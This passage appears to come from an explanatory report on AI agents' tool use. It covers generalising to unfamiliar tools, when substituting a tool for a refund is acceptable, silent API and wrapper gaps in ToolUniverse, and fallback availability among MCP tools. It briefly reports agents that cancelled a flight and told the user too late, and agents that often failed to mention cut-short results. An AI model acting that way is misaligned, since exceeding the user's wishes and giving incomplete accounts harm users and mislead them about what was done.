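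Their own method labels each training tool with its function, such as "search". It then trains the model so that its activations are similar for calls with the same function, even in different apps. Practice with a shop's product search can then help with a music app's song search. The probability that a call belongs to function $k$ is

$$p(k \mid \mathbf{z}) = \frac{\exp(\boldsymbol{\mu}_k^{\top}\mathbf{z}/\tau)}{\sum_j \exp(\boldsymbol{\mu}_j^{\top}\mathbf{z}/\tau)}$$

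where $\mathbf{z}$ is a vector computed from the model's activations and scaled to length one, $\boldsymbol{\mu}_k$ is the typical direction for function $k$, and $\tau$ controls how sharply the probabilities differ. Training raises the probability of the correct function and pushes different functions apart.

On tasks that needed unfamiliar apps, adding this to ordinary reinforcement learning raised Qwen3.5-9B's success rate from 61.2% to 70.0%. The largest gain, 10.7 points, came with a different training method.

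Those unfamiliar tools were all in the registry and suited the tasks, as a music app's search suits finding a song. The results therefore don't support substituting another tool when the right one is missing, such as using `transfer_funds` for a refund.

The formula is also closed-set, because it covers only the labelled functions. The effect on the refund request could depend on the labels. Training would make the model represent transfers and refunds more similarly if they shared the label "move money", and less similarly if they had separate labels.

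What remains in dispute is when an agent may use a tool that was not made for the task. The answer depends on whether the tool achieves the user's goal, whether the action can be undone, and whether the user knows about the change of plan:

| Possible substitute | Achieves the goal? | Can it be undone? | What to do |
|---|---|---|---|
| `reverse_charge`, which issues refunds under another name | Yes | With difficulty | Use it with the usual checks for a refund |
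| `find_charge`, which looks up a charge | No, but it may help staff | Nothing to undo | Use it, and say that the refund hasn't happened |
| A $40 goodwill credit | Partly, as the charge remains | With difficulty | Offer it only if the company allows it, and wait for the customer to agree |
| `transfer_funds` between the customer's accounts | No | Usually | Don't use it |

A substitute tool must first meet the user's goal, because explaining a useless transfer honestly doesn't make it useful. STEWARD's instructions sensibly allow a cheaper tool only if there is evidence that it has the same preconditions and effects, and they forbid describing a "merely similar" tool as a substitute. A transfer fails this test because it leaves the charge in place.

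An agent may learn by trying an action only if the action can be undone. Gao and colleagues' warning about trying out tools that change data also applies here, so *ToolCompass*'s case for trials is much stronger for lookups than for payments.

If a substitute would give the customer something different, the assistant must tell them before it acts. The agents that cancelled the flight told the user what had happened, but too late to help. AgentAbstain's strict rule still allows a reasonable offer, since asking "Would a $40 credit do instead?" lets the customer decide before anything changes.

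### When a tool exists but lacks something

Some tools can do only part of what the user needs. *Silent Failures in Agent–Tool Interaction* (Singh, Gopalan and Narayanan, 2026) audits ToolUniverse, a platform that connects AI agents to scientific databases and software. It looks for calls that appear to succeed but return too little for the task, without warning the agent or the user.

They confirmed 91 such failures in 198 test cases across 15 resources. They built the cases around suspected gaps, so this isn't a typical failure rate. Of these failures, 52 arose in the resources' APIs (the interfaces other software uses to access them) and 25 in the wrappers that connect those APIs to agents. The most common problem was missing data or fields.

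For example, the website of AMPSphere, a database of antimicrobial peptides, shows each peptide's predicted activity, but its API omits it. ChIP-Atlas, a resource on gene regulation, offers one type of analysis on its website but not through its API. For ClinVar, a database of genetic variants, the API shows which submissions contribute to a variant's overall classification, but the wrapper drops that field.

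An agent can easily overlook these gaps because a relevant tool exists and returns valid output. Singh and colleagues found that the agent usually reported obvious errors, such as a failed authorisation, but often didn't mention that results might be cut short.

Suppose the payments company adds `find_charge` and `issue_refund`. If `find_charge` returns only the latest 100 charges, the assistant might tell a customer that an older $40 charge doesn't exist. It should say instead that it can see only the latest 100. If `issue_refund` always refunds the full charge, it fits a request to refund the $40 charge but not a request for $40 back from a $100 charge. Refunding all $100 would be a substitution, even though the tool's name matches the request. The assistant should say that it can refund the whole charge but not part of it, and send the request to staff.

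The best remedy depends on where the gap is. If the website offers a function that the API lacks, the assistant can direct the user there. If a wrapper drops a field, the developer can restore it. Singh and colleagues recommend that tools provide a machine-readable list of their missing functions and unsupported parameters. Without such a list, an assistant may be unable to know that `find_charge` stops at 100.

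### How often is there a fallback?

A developer can prepare for a tool's failure by approving an alternative. To find out how many alternatives exist, Tang and colleagues extracted 1.3 million tools from the source code of public Model Context Protocol servers. They sorted 953,172 of them into 58,915 capabilities, each meant to contain tools that do the same job. Although 24.8% of the capabilities contained only one tool, 98.5% of the sorted tools had at least one alternative.

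Both figures can be true because popular capabilities contain many tools. The single-tool capabilities account for about 14,600 tools, or 1.5% of the total, while 74% of tools have at least 20 alternatives. For a developer who needs many different functions, the 24.8% better reflects the risk of having no fallback, since it counts each function once. Neither figure measures how often users need a function that has no fallback. The study also omits functions with no tool at all, because it derived its capabilities from existing tools.

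Judging by recent updates, tools with no alternative were no more neglected than others. Of the projects behind single-tool capabilities, 47.5% had been updated in the previous 90 days, compared with 39.3% of projects whose capabilities all had alternatives.

Some tools that look like alternatives don't do the same job. In a sample of 200 pairs of tools from the same capability, a language model judged 85% to be comparable, and its judgments closely matched those of two human reviewers on a subset. Many errors involved tools that do different things with the same resource, such as transferring and refunding a customer's money.

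Even real alternatives can vary in quality. In 60% of the groups compared, some projects had been active recently and others hadn't. Each of ten groups chosen to cover different security problems included tools with and without security alerts. A developer should therefore vet a fallback before the first tool fails, rather than leave the choice to an agent mid-task.

A public refund tool may not help the payments company, because it would need access to the system that took the $40 and permission to reverse the charge. The study also excludes closed-source servers, which probably include many companies' internal payment tools. For refunds, a staff member with access to the payment system is the more dependable fallback.
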